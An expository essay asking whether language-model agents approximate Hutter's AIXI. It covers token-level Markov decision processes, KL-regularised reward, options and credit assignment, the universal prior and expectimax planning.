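# Language models as long-horizon agents in token space, and whether they approximate AIXI

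## The claim and the background it needs

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Companies now run these models as agents. The model writes a command, a computer executes it and returns the result as text, and the model then writes the next command. Some researchers hold that these agents come to approximate AIXI as they become competent at longer tasks. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an agent that learns and plans, formulated by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2000.

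### Language models, from prediction to action

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. For example, "unhelpful" might be split into "un", "help" and "ful". The model assigns each token in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far. A surrounding program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and calls the model again, repeating this thousands of times for a long answer.

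Developers first pretrain a language model by running it over an enormous body of existing text and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to give higher probability to the tokens that came next. They minimise log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was 1/2 and 3 bits if it was 1/8. The losses over a text add up to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the whole text, so a model with low loss is also a good compressor. After pretraining, the model can still adapt to the text in front of it without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For instance, after a few sentences in an invented code, it may continue in that code.

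Pretraining teaches a model to continue text but doesn't reward it for finishing a task. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning. The model produces complete answers or runs of work, a scoring procedure scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens in high-scoring runs more probable. The score may come from a second model that predicts what human raters would prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Unlike pretraining text, which existed before the model did, the runs used in reinforcement learning depend on the model's own outputs.

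The last ingredient is a loop that lets the model use tools. A program around the model detects tokens that form a command (search the web, open a file, run this code), executes the command and adds the output to the text. The model itself doesn't have to change, but its tokens now have effects outside the text. Such a loop can carry out large projects. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI runs that constructed a blowup proof for the forced Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that moved a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

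### Agents and environments

The theory of agents describes any such loop with a few terms, which a toy example can illustrate. A program has one bug, which is in function A in 60% of cases and in function B otherwise. A repair agent can run a test, repair A, or repair B. The test prints the name of the faulty function. A repair ends the episode. If the agent repaired the faulty function, it receives the message "accepted" and a reward of 1. Otherwise, it receives "rejected" and a reward of 0.

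A percept is what the agent receives after an action, including the reward. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. The environment is the rule that gives the probability of each percept after each history and action. For example, repairing A produces the percept "accepted" with probability 0.6 if the agent does it at once, but with probability 1 if the agent first runs a test that prints "A". The policy is the agent's rule, which gives the probability of each action after each history.

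The planning horizon is the number of future steps of reward that the agent takes into account, and it changes the best action even in this example. With a horizon of one step, the best action is to repair A immediately, for an expected reward of 0.6, since a test earns nothing by itself. With a horizon of two steps, the best action is to test first and then make the right repair, for a certain reward of 1. The agent runs the test only because doing so increases the reward it can expect from the repair.

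Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, writes the probability of a complete history as a product in which policy and environment alternate:

$$P(a_1e_1\dots a_He_H)=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t})\;\mu(e_t\mid h_{<t},a_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $e_t$ the percept that follows, $h_{<t}$ the history before that step, $\pi$ the policy, $\mu$ the environment and $H$ the number of steps. Suppose the repair agent tests with probability ½ and otherwise repairs A immediately. If it tests, it always acts on the test result. The history "test, B, repair B, accepted" then has probability ½ × 0.4 × 1 × 1 = 0.2.

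In this product, a language model can supply $\pi$ by writing the commands, or an estimate of $\mu$ by predicting what the terminal will print. One network may do both, but as Suwandi points out, the two jobs remain mathematically different, and a low loss on predicted actions does not limit the errors in predicted responses. Much of the disagreement about AIXI arises because some people have the first job in mind and others the second.

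AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives more weight to those that shorter programs can generate, and revises the weights by Bayes' rule as percepts arrive. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected total reward under that weighted mixture, a calculation that no computer can carry out exactly.

### The claim of July 2026

AIXI Labs, a small new non-profit in London, announced itself on 22 July 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. Its core team is Cole Wyeth, the founder and executive director; Hutter, the research director; and Aram Ebtekar, the founding research scientist. Wyeth is a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo who works on algorithmic probability and sequential decisions, with Hutter as an adviser. The organisation uses variants of AIXI to model the risks of advanced AI and possible safeguards,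 and hopes to extend the results to agents built on language models.

A reader made the boldest version of the claim in a comment under the AIXI Labs announcement. The reader proposed treating token space as the action space, and concluded that language models are "strongly competent, general long horizon actors, increasingly approximating AIXI". On this view, models navigate a landscape of tokens ever more efficiently. Pretraining expands the class of paths open to them, and later training constrains it. The reader also raised a serious doubt about whether anyone can build a map from actions in token space to actions in the spaces people care about. The tokens that spell out "delete the backup" are the same whether or not a tool can execute them. A model that is good at choosing tokens may also be good at getting things done in the world, but describing it as an actor in token space does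 not guarantee that.

Another participant, who wrote as a member of the organisation, made a claim nearly as bold: "The best known AIXI approximation is LLMs". This ranks LLMs above other known approximations, but they could still approximate AIXI poorly.

The announcement is more careful. AIXI Labs writes that it believes "long-horizon continual RL agents converge towards some version of AIXI" as they grow more powerful. ("RL" is reinforcement learning, and "continual" means that the learning never stops.) This claim is about agents that keep learning, whereas most deployed language models have fixed weights and adapt only within the text in front of them. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning among the practical weaknesses of today's models, along with very long contexts and robust planning. A reader could therefore accept the claim and still doubt that it applies to today's coding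 agents.

AIXI Labs says outright that the belief needs more rigour, and that it is unsure of both the path and the fidelity of the convergence. It gives four examples of what is unsettled:

- How to model an agent that is part of its own environment and reasons about itself as it improves.
- How limits on computation and model size interact with the preference for simple hypotheses. A short program that runs for a million years is simple, but no real network can use it.
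- How an ideal predictor should turn the universal prior into proper probabilities. Some programs in the mixture stop producing output, so the chances it gives to the possible next symbols can add up to less than one, and there is more than one way to deal with the shortfall.
- Whether some other predictor, of the kind that a computer can approach in the limit without ever reaching, is better than the one inside AIXI.

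Three of these concern prediction, and the fourth concerns the agent's model of itself. None addresses whether the training that companies use produces a planner that seeks reward. A critic in the same discussion found it plausible that one can define a sequence of long-horizon reinforcement learners that converge to something like AIXI. But the critic saw little reason to believe that real systems, trained by popular methods, will follow such a sequence, chiefly because AIXI solves a different problem from the one developers face.

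The announcement attributes a weaker claim to Wyeth, a provisional "modest stance" that AIXI is the minimal model rich enough to capture the problems of aligning a superintelligence. That could be true even if no trained system ever converged to AIXI, just as a frictionless pendulum is worth studying though none exists. The supporting argument is about traps, which are mistakes an agent can never recover from. Textbook reinforcement learning usually assumes there are none, but AIXI's environments include them. An agent that learns by trying everything will eventually fall into a trap, so any theory of safe learning has to address how agents generalise around them. This is a fair argument about which theory to study.

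The organisation also defends its choice of an ideal that nobody can compute. It would rather study efficient, provably correct algorithms if it had any for environments this general, but it thinks requiring methods to be tractable even in the worst case is too restrictive. AI has historically used learned heuristics on problems that are intractable in the worst case, and the organisation adds that today's systems already look more like AIXI than like textbook methods. This last remark is weak evidence that language models approximate AIXI, because a system can differ from textbook methods in many ways without resembling AIXI.

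Wyeth wrote in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (March 2026) that people who work on the foundations of agency often use AIXI as a negative example, while many leading machine learning researchers seem to view it more favourably.

### Solomonoff but not AIXI

A competing view holds that language models approximate AIXI's method of prediction but not AIXI itself. Without actions and rewards, AIXI reduces to Solomonoff induction, which is Bayesian prediction starting from the universal prior. On this view, language models approximate a time-bounded version of Solomonoff induction that penalises slow programs as well as long ones.

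Some published work supports the half of the claim about prediction. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, argue that training approximates the universal prior, if loss reduction is interpreted as a search for shorter programs, and that next-token prediction then performs approximate Solomonoff induction. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, find some evidence, which they call preliminary, that frontier systems "roughly approximate" the ideal. Their paper makes no corresponding claim about AIXI, although two of the three belong to the core team of AIXI Labs. It does recommend using models of agency such as AIXI to help anticipate what future agents will do. Suwandi warns that this whole line of work motivates the comparison with an ideal predictor but does not establish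 that any deployed model is close to one.

The case against the other half is that predicting human text cannot supply some of AIXI's abilities. One LessWrong commenter gave the example that nobody could learn to beat AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's leading players of the board game Go, from a record of human games played before 2014, because the winning moves are not in the record. To find them, a learner has to play, see what happens and search, which AIXI does by construction and a text predictor does not do at all.

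This argument seems right about pretraining alone. It is weaker against the agents of 2026, because reinforcement learning lets a model generate its own experience, and the loop with tools lets it try things and see the results. It is unclear whether that closes the gap. Genewein and colleagues describe pretraining as a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression, to which the AIXI recipe would add explicit planning and decision-making. They leave open how closely current scaffolding meets that ideal, and to what extent models tuned by reinforcement learning have learned to make such decisions implicitly. Hutter also co-authored that report.

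### Possible, informative, or like AIXI

People who argue about whether a language model "is" an agent of this sort are often answering different questions.

A language model can trivially be described as an agent, because any rule that gives probabilities to tokens after each history satisfies the definition of a policy. A program that picks tokens at random satisfies it too. One can even supply a goal, since every policy, including the random one, maximises a reward that is always zero.

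It is harder to settle whether the agent description is informative, because another description is equally true. *A non anthropomorphized view of llms* describes a model as a generator of token sequences, and safety as bounding the probability of undesirable ones, though it acknowledges that people can mostly describe "undesirable" only by example. The agent description is compatible with this view, and is useful if it allows forecasts that would otherwise be hard to make. If the repair agent's usual command for running tests stops working, someone who thinks of the model as trying to get a repair accepted can predict, without knowing any token probabilities, that it will look for another way to run them. The description is informative if such forecasts keep coming true in situations unlike those in training.

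Even if describing a system as an agent is informative, the system may not resemble AIXI. A chess program plans far ahead, and assuming that it is trying to win helps predict its moves. But its programmers gave it the rules, and it could not learn a new game from its percepts. The July comment therefore omits a premise needed to get from "competent" and "general" to "approximating AIXI". One would have to show that competence across many kinds of long tasks is hard to reach without approximating AIXI. Alternatively, one could define approximating AIXI as earning a lot of reward in many environments, but then the claim would mean little more than that the models are getting better.

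A proper test of the resemblance compares the agent with AIXI one part at a time: how well the model predicts, what happens to those predictions once its own outputs shape what it sees, whether and how it plans, what objective it pursues, how well it stays on track over a long task, and how it learns an unfamiliar environment while acting in it.

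## Choosing the next token as a sequential decision problem

The Markov decision process is the standard way to describe a sequence of choices in reinforcement learning. It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

### One answer, token by token

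Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, set up this process for a model that writes one answer to one prompt. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. The action is the next token, and the transition appends it to the state. The episode ends when the model writes a special end token. The reward usually arrives only then. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give every earlier token a reward of zero and the end token the score of the whole answer. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the complete answer and $R$ for its score:

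$$s_0=x,\qquad s_{t+1}=s_t a_t,\qquad r(s_t,a_t)=\begin{cases}R(x,y)&\text{if }a_t\text{ is the end token}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The token rewards add up to the score of the answer, so a policy that maximises one maximises the other.

The transitions are deterministic. If the text is "The cat" and the model chooses "sat", the next state is "The cat sat" with probability 1. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes these dynamics as "deterministic and known" and identifies the reward as the missing component, which developers have to supply from data. For a single answer, then, the model has no transitions to learn. In the notation of the previous section, $\mu$ gives probability 1 to an empty percept after every token except the last, so only the score can be uncertain. AIXI's huge collection of candidate environments would be of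 almost no use here. A model can become very good at single answers without having to learn how an unfamiliar environment responds to it, and such learning is a large part of what AIXI is for.

The problem is hard even though the dynamics are known. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that the process never visits a state twice, because the text only gets longer. A chess player can reuse what they know about a position when they reach it by a different route, but a language model has to generalise from texts that are only similar.

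One can also treat the whole answer as a single action with a single reward, which researchers call a contextual bandit. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the number of tokens still matters, even though the two views give any particular answer the same score. The paper takes the token budget $H$ as the horizon and gives the model a reward of 1 for every token of the budget that remains once it has reached a correct solution, so quicker solutions score higher. It compares fine-tuning a model to imitate $n$ correct solutions from an expert with fine-tuning it on scores for $n$ of its own attempts. In the worst case, any imitator falls short by at least about $H/\sqrt n$, whereas a simple method that uses scores falls short by about $H/n$. If $n$ grows in proportion to $H$, the gap between them grows as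 $\sqrt H$.

The proof assumes that the starting model produces varied solutions and has a fair chance of beating its own average. Setlur and colleagues found both properties in the pretrained models they checked, and their experiments on mathematics problems fitted the theory. So text length behaves like a real horizon even when the environment is fully known.

### Tools, users and percepts

When the model can run commands, as in *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (Wen, Liao and colleagues, 2024), each token-level transition has two possible cases. If token $w$ does not complete a command, the next state is $sw$ with certainty. If it does, the next state is $swe$, where the environment draws the percept $e$ with probability $\mu(e\mid sw)$. *Reinforcement Learning with Information-Theoretic Actuation* (Catt, Hutter and Veness, 2021) formalizes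 this for a related kind of agent. In that paper, the environment is deterministic while the agent is composing an action and random only when the agent sends it.

Suppose that a developer gives the repair agent from the previous section a failing test. One turn of its work might consist of these stretches of text:

| Stretch of text | Written by | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The request to fix the failing test | Developer | Percept |
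| "It could be A or B, so test first" | Model | Actions that affect only the model's own later choices |
| The command that runs the tests, with a marker that ends it | Model | Actions; the marker triggers execution |
| "Failure in B, line 12" | Computer | Percept |
| A command that rewrites line 12 of B | Model | Actions; a file changes |
| "File saved" | Computer | Percept |
| "I have fixed B", with a marker that ends the message | Model | Actions; control passes to the developer |

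If the command to run the tests is three tokens long, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.98, it issues the command with probability 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.84. The computer then reports a failure in B with probability 0.4. The history up to that point has probability 0.84 × 0.4, or about 0.34. The model determines only the first factor, because the second depends on the code.

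The labels matter for training. The basic algorithm that Han and Hu describe multiplies the reward by the gradient of the history's log-probability and moves the weights in that direction. This log-probability is a sum with one term for each token. The terms for percepts don't depend on the model's weights, so their gradient is zero, and only the tokens that the model wrote contribute to the update. Pretraining on a saved transcript of the same session would instead train the model to predict every token, including "Failure in B".

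The text also no longer describes the whole situation. The repository contains files that the agent hasn't opened, so the agent may be unsure of the next percept even though the computer is deterministic. Wen and colleagues leave this out for convenience. The general remedy is to treat the entire history as the state, as Majeed and Hutter (2020) do in *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning*. They note that, without further assumptions, no history ever repeats. The same is true of AIXI. With tools, the token process is the type of problem Hutter designed AIXI for, so the July commenter's proposal to use token space as the action space makes much more sense for an agent with tools than for a model that answers a single question.

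### From a reward to token probabilities

Developers rarely maximise reward alone. They also penalise the model for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is often the same model before reinforcement learning. The objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big]$$

where $\beta>0$ is the price of drift. The expected value of the log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, so researchers call this KL-regularised reward.

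One can solve it backwards from the last token. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best total still obtainable from state $s$, with $V^*=0$ once the answer has ended, and let $s'$ be the state after token $a$. Collect everything that depends on the choice of $a$ into

$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)+V^*(s')$$

In state $s$ the agent has to choose probabilities $p(a)$ that maximise $\sum_a p(a)\,[Q^*(s,a)-\beta\log p(a)]$. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one token to another must gain nothing, so $Q^*(s,a)-\beta\log p(a)$ has to be the same for every token. That makes $p(a)$ proportional to $\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\beta)$, and the common value turns out to be $V^*(s)$:

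$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta},\qquad V^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

These formulas come from older work on reinforcement learning, and Rafailov and colleagues brought them to the token-level process. They have the same shape as the last layer of a language model, which produces a number for every token (a logit) and converts the numbers into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising. One can therefore read the logits as values of $Q^*$. Taking logarithms gives a relation that holds token by token:

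$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V^*(s')-V^*(s)$$

Suppose the repair agent knows that the fault is in B and has to choose between the tokens "A" and "B". The reference model gives each a probability of ½, and the reward is 1 for B and 0 for A. The optimal policy chooses B with probability 0.73 when $\beta=1$ and 0.98 when $\beta=0.25$. The two $V^*$ terms account for future reward. They make the command to run a test more probable than under the reference model, because it leads to a state of higher value.

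### Any policy is optimal for some reward

The relation also works in reverse. Take any language model $\pi$ that gives every token some probability above zero (that is, a model with full support), and define the reward $r(s,a)=\beta\log\big(\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\big)$. If some other policy $\pi'$ now tries to maximise the KL-regularised objective, the reference model cancels and its total is

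$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi'(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi'(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]\le 0$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best possible total is therefore zero, and a policy reaches it by behaving exactly like $\pi$. Every full-support model, including a program that picks tokens at random, is optimal for some reward. The calculation doesn't depend on where the next state comes from, so it also covers agents with tools.

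Rafailov and colleagues reach the same conclusion for single answers, and note that the resulting reward may not be smooth or well-behaved. Blondel and colleagues strengthen this to a one-to-one correspondence between token-level rewards and logits, for texts of bounded length. A policy alone doesn't determine the logits, because adding the same constant to every logit in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged. The rewards that fit a given policy therefore differ only by terms that cancel when summed over the answer.

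With the KL penalty, a reward that is always zero makes only the reference model optimal, not every policy. But for any given model, we can still construct a reward that makes it optimal. The statement "this model is an agent that maximises reward in token space" is therefore true of every model, and we can't use it alone to predict what any of them will do. AIXI has a similar problem, since any policy is near-optimal under some prior.

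Blondel and colleagues give another reason not to be impressed that a model's policy is optimal for some reward. For a vocabulary of size $V$ and an answer of length $T$, the computation needed to turn a policy into its reward grows as $VT$, while the computation needed to turn a reward into its optimal policy grows as $V^T$. A reward that matches a finished model is therefore easy to compute, and its existence is no evidence that training has solved the much harder problem of finding the optimal policy for a given reward.

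### Restrictions that give the description content

Requiring the reward to arrive only at the end is not enough, because the final state contains every word of the answer and the reward can still depend on all of them. Blondel and colleagues use this fact when they note that one can always move the entire reward to the last step.

The agent description can be tested if its proposer limits what the reward can depend on, names the reward before looking at the model's behaviour, and uses the same reward on new tasks. Suppose the proposed reward for a coding model depends only on the contents of the files its answer would produce. For a single answer, the optimal policy gives $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$. Two answers that produce the same files have the same $R$, so training to the optimum must multiply their probabilities by the same factor.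 If training tripled the probability of answers with cheerful comments outside the files, but left the probability of answers with the same files and no such comments unchanged, then either the proposal is false or training stopped well short of the optimum.

A second approach puts the restriction on the training data. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that language models trained on next-token prediction already contain a reward model. Their proof assumes that the training text consists of demonstrations by near-optimal experts, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives a similar result for fine-tuning on demonstrations, where the log-probability of a token splits into a task reward and a change in value that cancels over the whole text. The assumption is sensible for curated worked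 solutions. For text from the open web, it would mean that people nearly always write the best thing they could have written, and the resulting reward mostly reflects what people tend to write, including their mistakes.

Human preferences can also supply the restriction. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small open model to summarise Reddit posts by direct preference optimisation, a method that adjusts the model to favour whichever of two answers a person preferred. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry level to management. The log-ratio between the trained and reference models changed mainly at the false tokens, although the training data only ranked whole summaries. They acknowledge that this is one illustrative example.

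They also searched for more probable summaries by keeping the five best partial texts at each step, which by their theory amounts to searching for higher reward. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred these summaries to the human-approved ones 10–15% more often than it preferred summaries written without the search. Wider searches made the summaries far longer and worse. So the reward inside the model generalised to new posts up to a point, beyond which it no longer matched what people wanted.

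### Tokens, commands, messages and tasks

People who use a coding agent usually think in units larger than tokens, such as the task or perhaps the commands and messages along the way. Reinforcement learning describes these units as options, which are actions extended over time. An option consists of a set of states in which it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule for when it stops. "Run the tests" is an option that takes a few tokens and stops at the end-of-command marker. "Fix the bug" is much longer, contains many commands, and stops when the tests pass or the agent gives up. The value of starting an option is the reward expected while it runs plus the discounted value of the state in which it stops.

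The program around a model enforces the boundaries of commands and messages because it acts on their markers, but nothing enforces the boundary of a subtask such as "find out which function is faulty". A token policy can behave as if it had that option, by continuing the search until it succeeds, even if no part of the network corresponds to the option. A planning horizon also means little unless its unit is stated. The repair agent has to look two steps ahead if a step is a command, and perhaps thirty if a step is a token.

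Majeed and Hutter determine whether the unit an agent uses matters in environments as general as the ones AIXI faces. In their construction, an agent with four actions first chooses a pair of actions and then one of the pair. More generally, $d$ choices among $b$ symbols can encode $b^d$ actions. Between these choices, the agent receives a dummy observation (for example, the last real one again) and a reward of zero. Only the completed code reaches the real environment.

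If an agent discounts future reward by $\gamma$ per action, and each action is split into $d$ smaller choices, it should discount by $\lambda=\gamma^{1/d}$ per choice, so that the total discount over a complete action is still $\gamma$. Majeed and Hutter prove that, with this adjustment, any policy within $\lambda^{d-1}\varepsilon$ of the best value in the split problem is within $\varepsilon$ of the best value in the original. With $\gamma=0.99$ and 100 choices per action, the tolerance shrinks by only about 1%.

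The split lengthens the horizon. An agent with $\gamma=0.99$ looks about 100 actions ahead, since $1/(1-\gamma)=100$. After the split, it has to look about 9,950 choices ahead to see equally far. This is no problem for an ideal agent like AIXI, which has unlimited computation, but a real agent has to learn which of several thousand small choices made the difference.

Splitting an action into smaller choices can also help. Hutter had earlier shown that a finite set of states can summarise all histories well enough for near-optimal action, but his bound on the number of states grows exponentially with the number of actions. When the agent chooses each action one bit at a time, the bound grows only with the sixth power of the logarithm of the number of actions. For 100,000 actions, the old bound raises a number to the 100,000th power, while the new one contains a factor of $17^6$, about 24 million.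 The bounds limit how many states are needed, but they don't provide a way to find them.

Real commands differ in length, which a fixed $d$ doesn't allow for. A discount factor of 0.999 per token would reduce the value of everything after a 500-token command by 39%, and push the agent towards short commands for no good reason. Wen and colleagues avoid this by discounting only between commands. Catt and colleagues use a stop symbol, so that actions can have any length up to a limit.

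Catt and colleagues also use a language model to decide how to split actions into bits. Their agent chooses bits, and a decoder turns them into an action using a language model that assigns short codes to probable actions. With a model trained on grandmaster chess games, a sensible four-move continuation of a standard opening took 10 bits, and a disastrous one took 40. An agent that flips a coin for each bit plays roughly as the language model would, so its random exploration is sensible. Catt and colleagues prove that a choice of bits has the same value as the action it produces. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) presents the scheme as a way to unify all action spaces into one, whether the agent plays chess, drives a car or writes programs. The language model serves as a prior over actions and a separate agent chooses among them, which differs from treating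 the language model itself as the agent.

### Credit for tokens and credit for turns

Two ways of splitting a command into actions can have the same optimal value but differ in how easy they are to learn. Wen and colleagues estimated the difference for a vocabulary of 32,016 tokens and commands of up to 256 tokens. An algorithm that treats each command as a single action must choose among about $10^{1153}$ actions, whereas one that works token by token considers about 8 million options in total. The set of possible commands is the same size in both cases, but the token-level agent never compares them all at once. Their algorithm places the reward for a command on its last token and passes it back through the earlier ones. They used it to train CodeLlama-7B, a coding model, to write data-analysis programs and improve them after seeing the results. On one dataset, the reward rose from 0.75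 to 0.93 over about 500 interactions as the model moved from a stock method to a tuned neural network. The algorithm also beat a version of the standard method for training on human feedback, though the two differ in more than the level at which they assign credit.

Han and Hu explain why the choice of level gets harder for long runs. Training systems often generate text with one piece of software and update the weights with another, and the two give slightly different probabilities even for identical weights. The usual correction multiplies each sample by the ratio of the two probabilities. A correction for the whole sequence multiplies together the ratios of all its tokens. If every ratio were just 0.1% above 1, the product over 10,000 tokens would be about 22,000, and a few samples would outweigh all the rest. A separate correction for each token stays close to 1, but it corrects only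 the choice of token in each state, not the mixture of states that the old policy visited. This omission is serious for a long-running agent because an early change of plan alters every state that follows. A correction for each turn (everything the model writes between two percepts) would have a milder version of both problems.

*Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) examines which tokens in a turn carry the useful signal. A model played Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and wrote out some reasoning before its moves. The paper computes an "energy" for each token from the logits of a frozen copy of the model and treats it as a measure of uncertainty. The average energy of the move tokens correlated with how much the reward varied between attempts (coefficient 0.54). The correlation was indistinguishable from noise for the reasoning tokens alone and for all tokens together. This suggests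 that an algorithm that spreads credit evenly over a turn wastes much of it.

But the result comes from one game, and the reasoning may still determine the move. Up to a sign, this energy is the same formula as $V^*$ above with $\beta=1$, and adding a constant to all the logits changes it without changing any token's probability. Its connection to uncertainty is a pattern observed in trained networks, not a consequence of the formula. None of these studies varies the level of credit while holding everything else fixed, so they explain why the level should matter but don't show which level trains the better agent.

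### From tokens to the actions people care about

The reader who called language models competent actors in token space, in the discussion of the AIXI Labs announcement, doubted that anyone could build a map from there to the actions people care about. For commands, the map exists, and Catt and colleagues write it down for their own agent. To find the probability that an agent issues a given command, add up the probabilities of all the strings that the surrounding program would read as that command:

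$$\Pi(\text{command}\mid s)=\sum_{\text{strings that decode to it}}\;\prod_i\pi(w_i\mid s,w_{<i})$$

To get the probability of an outcome, such as "the tests pass", one also has to multiply by the environment's probabilities $\mu$ and sum over all the histories that end in that outcome. The sum is infeasible to compute, but one can estimate it by running the agent many times and counting how often the outcome occurs, as benchmarks for coding agents do.

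The equations are fractal in the sense that they repeat at every scale, since the value of a token, a command or an option has the same form. But a model can be skilled at one scale without being skilled at another. For example, it can write every command flawlessly and still choose the wrong commands to run.

The doubt is much stronger when "competence" means something other than reward in the task. The theorems of Majeed and Hutter and of Catt and colleagues preserve value across levels only if the token-level agent receives the same reward as the agent it replaces. They don't cover a model whose competence is low log loss. Suppose one model writes "production" where it should have written "staging" in 0.1% of software releases, and another does so in 2%. On the releases where "staging" is the right token, their losses differ by less than 0.03 bits, which would be negligible in the average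 over a long text. Over 1,000 releases, the first model sends about one untested version to customers, and the second sends about twenty.

The map also depends on $\mu$, so a benchmark estimate holds for the repositories, tools and users in that benchmark. If a company connects the same model to its own systems, the token policy is still the same function of the text, but commands have different effects and return different percepts. The agent's performance there depends on how quickly it works out how the new environment behaves, an ability it doesn't need for a single answer with known dynamics.

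## How AIXI predicts and chooses

AIXI is not given the rules of its environment, so it must learn them from its percepts while it collects reward. It needs a way to weigh hypotheses about the environment and a way to choose actions under those weights. Hutter's equation for AIXI combines the two.

### A weight for every program

In AIXI, a hypothesis about the environment is a computer program $q$ that reads the agent's actions and prints percepts. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, requires the program to print each percept before it reads the next action, so that an action can never change the past. If $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits, its weight in the universal prior is

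$$w(q)=2^{-\ell(q)}$$

A program's weight is the probability of writing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and an 11-bit program has half that.

Such a program makes definite predictions, so updating is simple. After each step, AIXI discards every program that would have printed a different percept and divides the remaining weights by their total. Suppose an agent can go left or right at each step, and only three programs exist:

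| Program | Length | Left pays | Right pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 bits | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 12 bits | 0.6 | 1 |
| C | 9 bits | 0 | 0 |

C is the shortest and starts with 62% of the total weight. The agent goes left and receives 0.6, which rules out C. A is two bits shorter than B, so it has four times the weight. The posterior weights are therefore 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B.

The real AIXI considers infinitely many programs. One of them behaves like A for 1,000 steps and then changes, and no percept can rule it out before then. But that program has to specify when to change, and a number of that size takes about ten more bits, so the program has roughly a thousandth of A's weight. This preference for short programs lets AIXI generalise from what it has seen.

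Programs of this kind also cover noisy environments, because a program can include a record of coin tosses. A record of $n$ tosses adds $n$ bits, so each possible sequence of tosses gets $2^{-n}$ of the weight, just as a fair coin requires. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes noisy environments as mixtures of deterministic ones. An equivalent form of the prior therefore ranges over environments $\nu$ that give probabilities:

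$$\xi(e_1\dots e_n\mid a_1\dots a_n)=\sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_1\dots e_n\mid a_1\dots a_n)$$

Here $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\nu$, and $\xi$ is called the universal mixture. Updating now follows the usual form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment gave to the latest percept. Without actions, this is Solomonoff induction.

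Rewards are part of the percept, so the programs also determine what earns reward. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI starts out uncertain about the reward function as well as the environment's dynamics.

### Maximum over actions, average over percepts

To choose an action, AIXI works backwards from the end of its planning horizon. At the last step, it averages the reward of each action over the possible percepts and takes the action with the highest average. One step earlier, it does the same, but adds to each reward the value it has just calculated for the history that would result. If $V_k(h)$ is the best expected reward over the next $k$ steps after history $h$, then

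$$V_k(h)=\max_a\sum_e\xi(e\mid h,a)\,\big[r+V_{k-1}(hae)\big],\qquad V_0=0$$

where $r$ is the reward in percept $e$. This alternation of maximum and average is known as expectimax. The longer history $hae$ on the right includes the imagined percept, so AIXI evaluates each imagined future with the weights it would have there.

Writing out all $m$ steps and inserting the sum over programs gives the AIXI equation, here with the horizon counted so that $m$ is the number of rewards:

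$$a_t^*=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m-1}}\sum_{e_{t+m-1}}\big[r_t+\dots+r_{t+m-1}\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\dots a_{t+m-1})\,=\,e_1\dots e_{t+m-1}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

- $a_t^*$ is the action AIXI takes at step $t$, and "arg max" picks the action for which everything to its right is largest.
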